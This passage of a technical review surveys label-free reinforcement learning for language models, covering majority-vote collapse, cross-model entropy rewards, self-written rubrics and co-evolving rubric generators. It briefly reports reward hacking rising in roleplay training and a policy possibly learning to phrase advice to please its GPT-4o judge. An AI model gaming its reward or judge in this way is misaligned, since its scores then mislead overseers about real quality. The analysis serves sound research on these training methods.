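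3. After two more rounds the odds are 40 to 3, or 93%.
4. About 56% of groups of eight now contain no right answer at all. Their responses all tie, so these groups give no signal.
5. In nearly all the other groups the wrong answer still wins, so the right one keeps losing probability. The average reward approaches 1, which looks like success.

If the right answer had been the most common one, the same steps would have taken the policy from giving it 62.5% of the time to giving it almost every time. This accounts for much of the early improvement. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes, the policy ends up giving only that answer, while the different lines of reasoning that lead to it keep their relative probabilities.

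In their experiments, training on votes at first matched or beat training on true labels on three maths benchmarks, but later the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Tuning delayed the collapse, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. When they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time with an entropy reward, only three answers switched between right and wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model only became more certain.

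Taking more samples corrects only some of the errors in majority voting. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of error. A small sample may miss the policy's most likely answer, and more samples fix that. But if the most likely answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the policy gives the right one 40% of the time. The right answer wins a majority vote about 32% of the time with five samples, but only about 5% of the time with 65.

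In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a difficult maths competition. The share of responses that agreed with the majority approached one, the pseudo-labels were almost always wrong throughout, and accuracy fell to zero. The model had solved only 0.8% of the problems before training, so it had little accuracy to lose, and the run is better evidence about problems far too hard for the model than about voting in general. Plain majority voting collapsed in three of the study's 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

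Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on individual problems falls. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 and tracked its accuracy on each problem. Overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, but accuracy fell on 53.8% of the problems. Among the problems that got worse or stayed unsolved, the right answer received about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none by the final third of training.

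The flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, is a useful warning sign that can be measured without an answer key. It rises while answers are still competing and drops before accuracy does. Lin and colleagues used it to reduce the reward on unstable problems, give some credit to common minority answers, and sometimes skip problems on which the vote had settled after a period of competition. This raised the Llama model's average on four maths benchmarks to 29.2%, compared with 24.1% for plain voting.

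### Why more problems can make collapse worse

In experiments by He and colleagues, training was stable for 600 steps with 128 problems or fewer but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. The sharpening argument treats each problem separately, so it can't explain why the number of problems matters.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on what problems share. Take $N$ problems with two possible answers each, and write the log-odds of one answer to problem $i$ as

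$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

Here $u_i$ affects only that problem, while $v$ affects every problem, as a general preference for short answers or for a particular number would. The constant $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared effect. Each $u_i$ gets only $1/N$ of the training signal, but $v$ collects signal from all the problems. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle on its own answer, while a small accidental tilt in $v$ keeps growing at the same rate. Eventually the tilt has enough time to drag every problem to the same answer. The critical number of problems is roughly

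$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\, G(a)}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial tilt and $G(a)$ is larger when the model's initial confidence $a$ is lower. Halving $\lambda$ makes $N_c$ about four times as large. If the model starts out confident enough, above about 79% in the version with three samples per problem, a small shared tilt shrinks instead of growing.

In experiments on a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory is not yet much use for predicting collapse, because its predictions for the Transformer were right no more often than always predicting collapse. Collapse can also happen with small datasets, as Wang and colleagues saw with only 30 problems.

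He et al. use the time a model takes to collapse as a practical indicator of how much it will gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with true labels. Their Model Collapse Step is the training step at which fewer than 1% of the voting rewards are correct, which can happen only if nearly every response earns a reward it doesn't deserve. Models that reach this step later tend to gain more. Seven models reached it after between 14 and 195 steps. Measuring this used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven on true labels.

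This test needs ground truth, although they say it doesn't. By their own definition, someone has to compare the voting rewards with the true ones to know when accuracy falls below 1%. The test saves computation, but a developer can't use it to choose which model to train on health advice, where there is no answer key.

### When wrong votes cancel out

Although voting can reinforce wrong answers, it often does almost as well as true labels for a while. Wilson and colleagues explain this by the effect that prompts in a batch have on one another. A GRPO update adds up the contributions of many prompts and applies the total to one set of weights. At ordinary batch sizes, a prompt's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output for that prompt, and the rest comes from the other prompts.

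Suppose each prompt contributes a signal of one unit in a useful direction that all prompts share, plus an error of five units in a direction of its own. Over 256 prompts, the signals add up to 256, but the errors point in different directions and add up to only about $5\sqrt{256} = 80$. If the errors all pointed the same way, they would add up to 1,280, still five times the signal.

To see which case applies, Wilson and colleagues computed the updates that different rewards would produce from the same responses of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, before any training. They compared each with the update from true labels and corrected for the noise in the choice of prompts. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one and −1 the opposite:

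| Reward | Match with the true-label update |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.997 |
| True labels, about 20% flipped at random | 1.011 |
| True labels, about 20% flipped according to response length | 0.287 |
| True labels, about 31% flipped according to response length | −0.129 |
| Trained reward model | 0.982 |
| Self-certainty | 0.902 |
| Response length alone | −0.415 |

The score just above 1 is due to sampling error. Whether the errors follow a common rule matters most. A fifth of the labels can be wrong at random without changing the direction of the update, but the same number of errors ruins that direction if they are tied to length. Majority voting does well because its errors have little in common from one problem to the next. For example, the policy drops a sign in one problem and miscounts cases in another.

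This also explains how training can correct answers that the majority vote gets wrong. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 training steps on other problems, with the majority vote as the reward, its majority answer was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as resampling without training would produce.

After those 20 steps, voting had improved the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 almost as much as true labels had (23.7 points against 26.2), but it had improved the accuracy of a 64-sample vote much less (2.6 points against 9.9). Voting mostly taught the model to give its majority answer on the first try. The measurements of direction also leave out groups in which the responses were all right or all wrong, because true labels give no update there. The second eight-sample example is such a group, so the measurements don't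 include its harmful update.

Wilson and colleagues' runs lasted only 20 steps, so their results don't contradict the evidence of collapse. Even over a few steps, the errors accumulated slightly faster than random ones would have. In Ding's account, a small shared error of this kind grows into collapse. Training on votes can produce a bad policy after a thousand steps even if every update is in nearly the right direction.

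### Checking the majority

One remedy is to teach the policy to check the winning answer. In CoVerRL, the method of Pan and colleagues, one model writes solutions and also verifies them:

1. It writes 32 solutions, and a vote picks the pseudo-label.
2. It then acts as verifier and reads a sample of the solutions that reached this answer. If it does not judge most of them correct, the problem is left out of the update.
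3. The verifier earns a reward for accepting the majority answer and for rejecting the least common one.
4. When it rejects a solution, the model writes a revised one, which earns a reward for matching the pseudo-label.

With plain voting, the share of correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base fell from about 95% to 80% during training. With CoVerRL, it stayed above 90%, and the share of correct pseudo-labels rose from 75% to 88%. Across three models, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 4.7 to 5.9 points higher with CoVerRL than with plain voting. These accuracy gains include a second attempt whenever the model rejected its first solution. On first attempts alone, the gains were 2.7 to 3.8 points.

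Self-verification accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.0% to 86.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, so the model learned to check this kind of problem. But the verifier learns from the same votes it is meant to correct, much as ConsistRM trains a judge on its own majority verdicts. If the policy makes the same mistake on most problems of some type, the verifier learns to accept it. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, CoVerRL beat plain voting by 3.5 points on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but by only 1.0 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.4 on Qwen3-4B.

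Tool verification brings in evidence from outside the model. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, have a language model turn each solution into a short Python program and run it. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, that solution gets $\omega$ votes instead of one:

$$\tilde{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \mathbb{1}[a_i = a], \qquad w_i = \begin{cases}\omega & \text{if the check passes}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

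If all three right solutions in the first eight-sample example pass the check and none of the wrong ones do, the right answer wins by 6 votes to 5 with $\omega = 2$. The advantages now match those an answer key would give.

For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.8% with plain voting to 20.8%. On the easier MATH-500, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 74.6%, a gain well within the variation between runs. The approach is promising where a program can do the checking, but that excludes most open-ended tasks.

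Another way to catch a model's habitual mistakes is to ask different models. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had models from several developers solve each problem independently, then used their most common answer to choose among 12 solutions by Qwen3-235B. On AIME 2024, this gave 56.7% accuracy, compared with 36.7% for a vote among one model's samples. The difference is only six of 30 problems, but 56.7% is the highest accuracy possible when choosing from those 12 solutions.

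Liu used the panel to select answers and did not train on its verdicts, so its value as a reward is untested. Using it as one would also bring in supervision from several strong models. The panel fails when all its members share a misconception. If a model that is wrong gives the popular wrong answer with probability $s$, then $M$ models all agree on it with probability

$$s^M \cdot \Pr(\text{all } M \text{ models are wrong})$$

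This happened on none of the AIME problems, 3.0% of the science questions in GPQA, and 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broader multiple-choice test. Liu describes the rate as near zero in mathematics and higher in science, but on a mostly mathematical set of olympiad problems it was 4.0%, higher than on GPQA.

### Text without a final answer

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, where the answer is a number or a short expression that a program can extract and count. Gains are smaller even in other subjects with fixed answers. Wang and colleagues found that plain voting improved five models by between 4.7 and 17.1 points on MATH-500, but on GPQA the results ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 2.6. A page of advice has no final answer to count, so eight responses to the hypertension question would all differ, and an exact vote would produce no majority.

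EMPO, one of the methods that He and colleagues review, sorts a group of responses into clusters with similar meanings and rewards each response by the share of the group in its cluster. Suppose five of eight responses recommend diet, exercise and a visit to the doctor, two focus on measuring blood pressure at home, and one warns that some common painkillers can raise blood pressure. The rewards are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The warning may be the most useful advice in the eight responses, but training makes it less likely. A method that combined all eight into a single answer could keep it.

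The effect would be worse for a short story. If most of the policy's stories about a lighthouse end with the keeper finding an old letter, stories with that ending get the reward.

#### Cross-Model Entropy

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, measure confidence too, but with a separate model. A frozen verifier $\pi_\phi$ reads the response and reports how probable it finds each token. In the version with one reward per response,

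$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The reward doesn't require extracting an answer, so it works on any text. For their main experiments, Gorbett and Shirazi used a finer version that rewards each token separately, comparing it with the tokens at the same position in the other responses. This comparison is strange for free text, because the tenth word of one response may complete a stock phrase while the tenth word of another starts a new idea.

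They trained policies with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on general instructions, with a larger instruction-tuned Gemma model as the verifier. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared responses to 805 new prompts. The table gives the policies' average win rates, counting a tie as half a win. The rival is a version of the same model that its developer had trained further to follow instructions or match preferences:

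| Policy | Trained policy against its untrained version | Untrained policy against the rival | Trained policy against the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 71.4% | 23.0% | 34.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.0% | 7.2% | 6.5% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 61.2% | 4.0% | 9.2% |
| OLMo-1B, fine-tuned | 61.4% | 40.8% | 44.0% |

Every policy beat its untrained version, but the win rates were only 52.5% and 53.3% for policies that could already follow instructions. The policies did less well against the rivals. The Llama policy made no progress against them. Gorbett and Shirazi say that the OLMo policy matches the rival trained on preference data, though it lost to that rival more often than it won.

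A control experiment tested how much of the improvement depends on the verifier. After training with a verifier whose weights were random, the Qwen policy beat its untrained version in 55.8% of comparisons but beat the rival in only 22.8%, no better than before training. The win rates were 70.0% and 34.0% with the best real verifier, and 63.0% and 25.2% with the untrained policy as its own verifier. The useful signal therefore comes largely from a more capable model, which makes the method close to distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

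For a bland answer, the formula matters more than these win rates. Averaged over the policy's responses, and leaving aside the division by length, the verifier's surprise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[-\log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\phi) + H(\pi_\theta)$$

Training reduces both terms. Reducing the first makes the policy write more like the verifier, and reducing the second makes the policy's responses less varied. Without a penalty for drifting, the optimal policy would always give the single response to which the verifier assigns the highest probability.

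Conventional answers are often right when the question is about a fact. When asked for the French for "good evening", the policy trained with Cross-Model Entropy answered "bonsoir", while the rival OLMo model answered "Bonjour". Gorbett and Shirazi also show an empty, circular answer that was far less predictable to the verifier than a thoughtful one, so the reward does not favour every kind of empty text.

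The reward favours fluent cliché. If the verifier gives each token in a 20-token sentence a probability of 0.5, the average surprise is 0.69. Replacing one ordinary word with an apt but unexpected one, at a probability of 0.001, raises the average to 1.00. The reward therefore penalises a fresh image in a story just as it penalises a mistake. In health advice, it would favour "eat a balanced diet" over a specific warning that most responses leave out. Gorbett and Shirazi name drift towards the verifier's style as a risk and did not observe it, but their runs were short. Their evaluation also relied on language models, which may favour conventional prose for the same reasons as the verifier.

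#### Mutual predictability

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) applies agreement to labels instead of answers. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of labels in which each one is easy to predict from the others. For examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the aim is to make this sum large:

$$\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}\big)$$

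A label might say that a solution is correct, or that one piece of advice is better than another. The version for large datasets works in rounds:

1. The model labels every example, and the algorithm repairs contradictions, such as A being better than B and B also being better than A.
2. It divides the data into several parts and keeps examples that could contradict each other in the same part.
3. For each part, it trains the model on the labels of all the other parts, uses that model to relabel the part, and repairs any new contradictions.
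4. It merges the new labels, trains the model on them and starts again.

This method produces labelled data, not a reward for each response. A developer could use it for open-ended tasks by labelling which response in each pair is better, without human judgments, and training a reward model on those labels.

A consistent set of labels need not reflect quality. Labels that follow a rule such as "the longer response is better" or "the response with the more familiar structure is better" are very easy to predict from other examples and never contradict each other. If the model already leans towards such a rule, each round of relabelling could make the labels follow it more closely, and the conventional answer would win every comparison. One-off mistakes would tend to disappear, because nothing in the other examples predicts them. Errors that follow a common rule are the most likely to survive,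 and in the measurements of Wilson and colleagues, these were the errors that a larger batch could not cancel.

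## Rubrics drawn from a model's own pooled answers

Agreement rewards can penalise the most useful point in a group of responses because it appears in only one of them. Compute as Teacher (Jayalath et al., released September 2025, revised May 2026) also trains the policy using a group of its own responses, but first merges them into a single answer. This pseudo-reference takes the place of a reference answer written by a person or a stronger model. The model then writes a rubric from it.

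### From eight responses to a reward

A training step goes like this for each prompt:

1. The current policy writes eight responses.
2. A frozen copy of the initial policy reads the eight responses and merges them into a pseudo-reference. Its instructions are to reconcile differences, keep every key insight and not make the result much longer than the originals.
3. The same frozen copy reads the pseudo-reference and writes at least five specific yes-or-no criteria. Its instructions say that a high score should be very hard to get.
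4. GPT-4o checks each response against each criterion.
5. The share of criteria that a response meets becomes its reward, and GRPO updates the policy.

For a response $y$ and criteria $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the reward is

$$R(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{the judge answers yes to } c_i \text{ for } y\big]$$

Every criterion has the same weight. Jayalath and colleagues also subtract 1 from the score of any response longer than 750 tokens, which is enough to cancel a perfect score.

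Take the eight responses to the hypertension question from the discussion of voting. Suppose that the two on home measurement also mention diet, and that the one with the painkiller warning also covers diet, exercise and a doctor. The merged answer could contain all of this, and the rubric might then look like this:

| Criterion | Five on diet and exercise | Two on home measurement | One with the painkiller warning |
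|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a specific change of diet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends regular exercise | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advises a visit to a doctor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explains how to measure blood pressure at home | No | Yes | No |
| Warns that some painkillers raise blood pressure | No | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | 3/5 | 2/5 | 4/5 |
| **Advantage** | +0.21 | −1.46 | +1.88 |

Sorting the responses by meaning gave the painkiller response the lowest reward of the eight. With the rubric, it scores 4/5, the highest. But a rare point only helps a response that also covers most of the common ones. If the response had contained only the warning, it would have scored 1/5, with an advantage of −2.12.

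No model receives the user's question after the first step. Jayalath and colleagues left it out of the merging step so that the frozen copy would work from the eight responses instead of writing a ninth. In an early test on maths problems, omitting the question changed accuracy by only 0.004. Merging adds little compute to sampling, but eight responses and five criteria still require at least 40 verdicts from GPT-4o per prompt.

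### Merging compared with selecting

Merging eight responses can produce a better answer than the best of them, which is the limit for a method that picks one. The merged answer can take dietary advice from one response and instructions for measuring blood pressure from another. Merging can also correct mistakes in the responses if their errors are in different places.

The clearest evidence of correction comes from MATH-500, where answers can be checked. The merged answer differed from the majority vote on 14% of problems, and the net effect varied by model. Merging scored 0.86 for Qwen 3 4B, against 0.81 for the vote, and 0.75 against 0.74 for Gemma 3 4B. Both methods scored 0.53 for Llama 3.1 8B.

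On about 1% of the 500 problems, the merged answer was right even though all eight responses were wrong. One of these problems defines a sequence by $z_n = (z_{n-1}+i)/(z_{n-1}-i)$, starts it at $z_0 = 1/137 + i$, and asks for $z_{2002}$. The sequence repeats every three terms, so the answer is $z_1 = 1 + 274i$. One response set up the right division but kept a stray 137 in the denominator, and another made several mistakes with the same number. The frozen copy found these errors and gave the right value, which a vote could not have done because none of the eight responses had it.

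The merged maths solutions were about as long as the originals (639 tokens against 634), but had fewer equations and 53 lines instead of 81. This suggests that the model reused working from the responses rather than solving each problem from scratch.

On HealthBench, merging beat every way of selecting a response that Jayalath and colleagues tried:

| Method, without training | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
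|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| The response the model finds most predictable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| The response most predictable from the other seven | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| The model picks its own best response | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Merged answer | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

HealthBench probably favours merging somewhat, because its rubrics give points for what a response covers, and an answer merged from eight others tends to cover more.

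Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025), in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, tested merging by comparing whole responses with those of Gemini 2.5 models, and found more mixed results. When Command A, a model with 111 billion parameters, merged five of its own responses, the result beat the one that a reward model picked in 9 of 11 languages. Merging responses from five different models also beat selection, winning 65.4% of comparisons to selection's 61.0%. But with five responses from DeepSeek-V3 alone, merging won 59.0% and selection 58.9%. Compute as Teacher also draws all its responses from one model, so this last result suggests that they may not differ enough to be worth merging.

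Khairi and colleagues also found that small models were better at selecting answers than at merging them, whereas Jayalath and colleagues got good results from 4-billion-parameter models. This may be because the smallest merging model in Khairi and colleagues' study was rewriting the work of larger models, which could easily make it worse, while the merging model in Compute as Teacher starts out identical to the policy.

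### Why the merging model is frozen

Freezing the merging model gives the policy a stable target. If training updated both models, it would also change how that target is set, and the two could drift in the same direction unchecked.

*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) reports this kind of failure in CANON, a related method for problems with a final answer. CANON shows a frozen copy of the model one solution that reaches the majority answer, then trains the policy, which does not see that solution, to match the copy's next-token probabilities. When the copy instead shared the policy's changing weights, the two adapted to each other in a degenerate way. This supports the choice to freeze, though CANON trains on token probabilities rather than rubrics.

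A frozen model never gets better at merging, but its pseudo-references can still improve, because the policy gives it better responses to work with.

### Training on the merged answers

Jayalath and colleagues held out 500 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations for testing and used the rest, without their physicians' rubrics, for training and validation. They then compared several ways to learn from the merged answers, along with training on the physicians' rubrics themselves:

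| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Merging eight responses, no training | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on merged answers | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Reward for being equivalent to the merged answer | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Reward from self-written rubrics | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Reward from physicians' rubrics | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

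Llama improved from 0.29 to 0.38, the relative gain of about 30% that Jayalath and colleagues highlight. Gemma gained about 23% and Qwen about 10%. All three trained policies scored at least as well with a single response as the original models did by merging eight. The claim of nine times less computation comes from using one generation instead of nine (eight responses and a merge).

Fine-tuning on the merged answers had little effect and left Llama slightly worse. Supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate the wording of each merged answer, including the parts that don't matter, whereas a rubric lets it make the same points in different words.

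The equivalence reward is the direct judgement in this comparison, but it is a weak baseline. GPT-4o had to decide, as strictly as possible, whether a response was equivalent to the merged answer. Two long pieces of good advice are almost never equivalent, so in most groups every response probably scored zero and the policy learned nothing. The occasional positive judgements may have been close to arbitrary. Llama's fall to 0.18 shows how bad this signal can be. The experiment doesn't compare self-written rubrics with a judge that scores quality on a scale.

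Matching the physicians' rubrics is more impressive because the test used rubrics by the same group of physicians, which should have favored policies trained on their criteria. Self-written rubrics still did about as well for Qwen and Llama, and better for Gemma. Rewriting them during training may have helped, since criteria drawn from the policy's latest responses are likely to concern points that only some responses make, whereas GRPO can't learn from a physician's criterion that no response meets.

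For Gemma, the 0.04 lead of self-written rubrics over the physicians' is less secure than the standard errors of about 0.01 suggest. Jayalath and colleagues report the score of Gemma's merged answers as 0.39 in one comparison and 0.42 in another, a difference nearly as large as that lead.

### Mistakes that become criteria

Because the rubric comes from the policy's responses, it can turn their mistakes into requirements. Suppose six of the eight hypertension responses recommend sea salt as a healthy replacement for table salt. This is wrong because both are mostly sodium chloride, but the merged answer will probably repeat it and the rubric may require it. If that requirement is one of five criteria and all eight responses score the same on the other four, the six wrong responses get an advantage of +0.58 each and the two right ones get −1.73 each.

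If all eight responses make the mistake, they all meet the criterion, so it doesn't affect their advantages. But a later response that drops the claim could lose a fifth of its reward, which makes the mistake hard to unlearn.

GPT-4o's medical knowledge may well include the fact that sea salt is no better, but its instructions are to report whether a response meets the criterion, even if the criterion describes something undesirable. That knowledge can affect its judgment only when a criterion is loosely worded, such as one that requires the response to identify a diagnosis "correctly".

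One of the example rubrics from Jayalath and colleagues has this problem. A user supplied notes on a 71-year-old stroke patient and asked for a formal admission report. The rubric, written by Qwen 3 4B, required the report to record that the patient had no chest pain, no recent falls and no hypertension. None of these findings is in the notes, which give a blood pressure of 148/90. The rubric also listed a statin among the patient's medications, although the notes mention only warfarin. A policy trained on this rubric would be rewarded for inventing findings in a medical record. A rubric writer that could see the user's notes might have caught these errors.

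Other criteria test too much at once. One criterion in a rubric for a tuberculosis report lists eight patient details, from date of birth to facility name. A report with seven of them might get the same "no" as one with none.

### What GPT-4o contributes

GPT-4o was the judge both during training and on the 500 test conversations. The policies may have learned to phrase advice in ways that GPT-4o tends to accept, which would raise their test scores without making the advice better. This casts more doubt on the gains over the untrained policies than on the comparison with physicians' rubrics, because GPT-4o applied those rubrics too.

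Compute as Teacher uses no labels, but a stronger model made every judgement that the policy learned from. The earlier comparison of judges doesn't include the untrained policy's score from the same evaluator, so it can't show how much of the improvement would remain without a stronger judge.

### Pseudo-references and real references

These results seem to conflict with those of Gunjal and colleagues, who found that rubrics written without a reference answer trained a clearly worse policy than rubrics written with one. Their methods differed in several ways:

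| | Reference-free rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues | Compute as Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric generator | A separate model, such as o3-mini or GPT-4o | A frozen copy of the policy |
| What it reads | The prompt | An answer merged from eight responses |
| When it writes | Before training | During training, from the latest responses |
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| Scoring | One overall score after reading the rubric | A separate verdict on each criterion |

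In one experiment, Jayalath and colleagues varied only what the rubric generator was given. With Llama 3.1 8B as the policy, rubrics written from the question alone led to a score of 0.34, compared with 0.38 for rubrics written from the pseudo-reference. In the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a real reference also added about four points. Both results indicate that a generator writes better criteria when it is given an answer, and Compute as Teacher shows that this answer can come from the policy.

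More than half of Llama's improvement, from 0.29 to 0.34, came without any pooling, and pooling accounts for the rest. The stronger judge and the separate verdicts may explain part of the remaining difference between the two studies, but neither study varied them in a way that would show whether they do.

Neither study compared a pseudo-reference directly with a real one. CANON gives indirect evidence, because Gkountouras and colleagues also ran it with solutions they had checked against the answer key. The consensus version scored only half a point lower on AMC, a maths competition, but three points lower on the harder AIME 2024 and eight points lower on the science questions of GPQA. Training also made the model worse on problems where the majority was confidently wrong. A real reference seems to matter most when the model lacks knowledge, which is a concern for medical advice.

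### When the responses converge

Merging relies on differences between responses, and training makes the responses more alike. Jayalath and colleagues found that merging the trained policy's responses gave an answer hardly better than a single response, so the policy had little left to learn from the rubric. Even before training, merged answers to health questions stopped improving after about four responses, while those on MATH-500 kept improving up to eight. Similar responses also tend to meet the same criteria, so more groups have tied scores.

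This is milder than the collapse seen with majority voting. But the reported scores may not show a later decline, because Jayalath and colleagues tested the version of each policy with the best validation score. They suggest rewarding exploration to keep the responses diverse for longer. That might help, but it would also add responses that differ because they are wrong.

### Replacing the stronger judge

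Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed the stronger judge in *SERPO*. Frozen copies of the initial model write the rubric and check the responses, and only the policy changes. Wang and colleagues criticise rewards based on common claims because a point that most responses leave out never becomes part of the target. SERPO therefore looks for criteria that separate better responses from worse ones instead of merging them.

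It starts with a rubric written from the prompt and scores each new group of responses with it. From these scores it picks three well-separated responses, labels them good, normal and bad, and stores them. At intervals, the rubric generator reads the stored responses and proposes criteria that explain why some scored higher than others. SERPO then measures how useful each criterion is:

$$d = 4\,\mathrm{Var}(z)\cdot \max\left(0,\ \frac{C-D}{P}\right)$$

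Here $z$ is a stored response's score on the criterion, from 0 to 1, computed from the judge's probabilities for the two verdicts. This avoids many of the ties that yes-or-no verdicts would cause. Of the $P$ pairs of stored responses with different labels, the criterion ranks $C$ in the same order as the labels and $D$ in the opposite order. If the good, normal and bad responses score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is about 0.107 and every pair is in the right order, so $d$ is 0.43. If all three score 0.9, $d$ is zero. SERPO gives useful criteria more weight and deletes any criterion that stays among the least useful for three rounds in a row.

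With this method, two Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion parameters gained up to 20.63 points on HealthBench and up to 20.31 on ResearchQA. Their average over six benchmarks, four of which were not used in training, rose by up to 8.06 points. These gains can't be compared directly with those of Compute as Teacher, because Wang and colleagues trained on the test prompts, though without labels. They are still good evidence that a model can improve at open-ended tasks without a stronger judge, since the grader that produced the final scores was not used in training.

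In a longer run of 45 passes through the prompts, the 4-billion-parameter model also kept improving on HealthBench past the usual 30 passes. This may be because SERPO keeps replacing criteria that no longer separate the responses.

SERPO's labels are circular, however, because it ranks responses with the current rubric and keeps a new criterion only if it agrees with that ranking. If the first rubric favours confident advice over cautious advice, a criterion that rewards caution will contradict the ranking and get a usefulness of zero. Shared omissions also remain a problem. If no stored response warns about painkillers, a criterion that requires the warning gives them all the same score, and SERPO may delete it before the policy writes a response that meets it.

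## Training the rubric generator alongside the policy

A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves. Suppose one criterion for the hypertension question is that the response gives advice on exercise. At first, half of the policy's responses pass it, so nearly every group of eight contains both passes and failures. Once 95% of responses pass, about two thirds of the groups contain no failures, and in those groups the criterion no longer affects the advantages. Meanwhile, the policy may have developed a new fault that no criterion covers, such as quoting studies that don't exist.

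In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on writing tasks with fixed rubrics and measured the loss of signal. When a judge applied a checklist, the average score rose from 0.878 before training to 0.945 after 120 steps, and the share of groups in which every response tied rose from 19% to 53%. When the judge gave continuous scores instead, that share fell from 50% to 34%. So the loss also depends on how the judge turns criteria into a score.

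### Adding criteria during training

One remedy is to compare the policy's responses during training and add criteria for the differences between them, as *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) does. If one response about hypertension cites an unnamed study and another doesn't, the comparison could lead to a criterion against citing untraceable studies.

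Updating rubrics during training seems to give only small gains over keeping them fixed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, using seven benchmarks in medicine, science and psychology. Updating raised the average score from 59.4 to 59.5 for Qwen3-4B, from 64.0 to 65.4 for Qwen3-8B, and from 53.0 to 54.3 for Gemma 3 4B. They warn that new criteria may be based on superficial differences such as length or formatting.

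DR Tulu (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write long research reports. According to *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), DR Tulu uses GPT-4.1 to read the current responses and existing criteria and propose new criteria. It keeps these in a pool and filters out uninformative criteria.

Guan and colleagues used this strategy to train Qwen3-8B on health questions. The policy scored 42.3 on HealthBench, compared with 39.5 when a frozen Qwen3-8B proposed the new criteria and 38.9 with fixed rubrics. Most of the gain over fixed rubrics therefore came from the stronger generator rather than from updating the rubrics alone. GPT-4.1 cost about $186 per run.

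When Li, Chen and colleagues applied DR Tulu's method to roleplay, the trained policy scored 59.6, below the untrained policy's 60.9, and the share of responses with known reward-hacking patterns rose from 6.1% to 9.6%. On writing tasks, the method produced less reward hacking than fixed rubrics but no better quality. Both studies tested the rubric method outside DR Tulu's full system, which also trains the model to search and cite sources.

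### The two phases of EvoLM

Another approach is to train the generator so that it learns which criteria are useful. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) does this without human labels or a stronger model. One copy of Qwen3-8B serves as both policy and rubric generator, with a different prompt for each role, and a frozen Qwen3-1.7B is the judge. Training on about 271,000 prompts alternates between two phases of 50 steps each.

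In the policy phase, the generator writes a rubric for each prompt and the policy writes eight responses. The judge scores each response against the rubric from 0 to 1, and GRPO uses the score as the reward.

In the rubric phase, the generator writes eight rubrics for the same prompt. The judge applies each one to the same two responses, $a^+$, which the method treats as better, and $a^-$, which it treats as worse. A rubric $r$ for a question $q$ earns

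$$R(r) = 0.7\,\big[J(q,r,a^+) - J(q,r,a^-)\big] + 0.3\,F(r)$$

Here $J$ is the judge's score, the difference in brackets is the margin, and $F$ is 1 if the rubric's format is valid and 0 otherwise. A valid rubric has at least two criteria with positive weights that add up to roughly 1.

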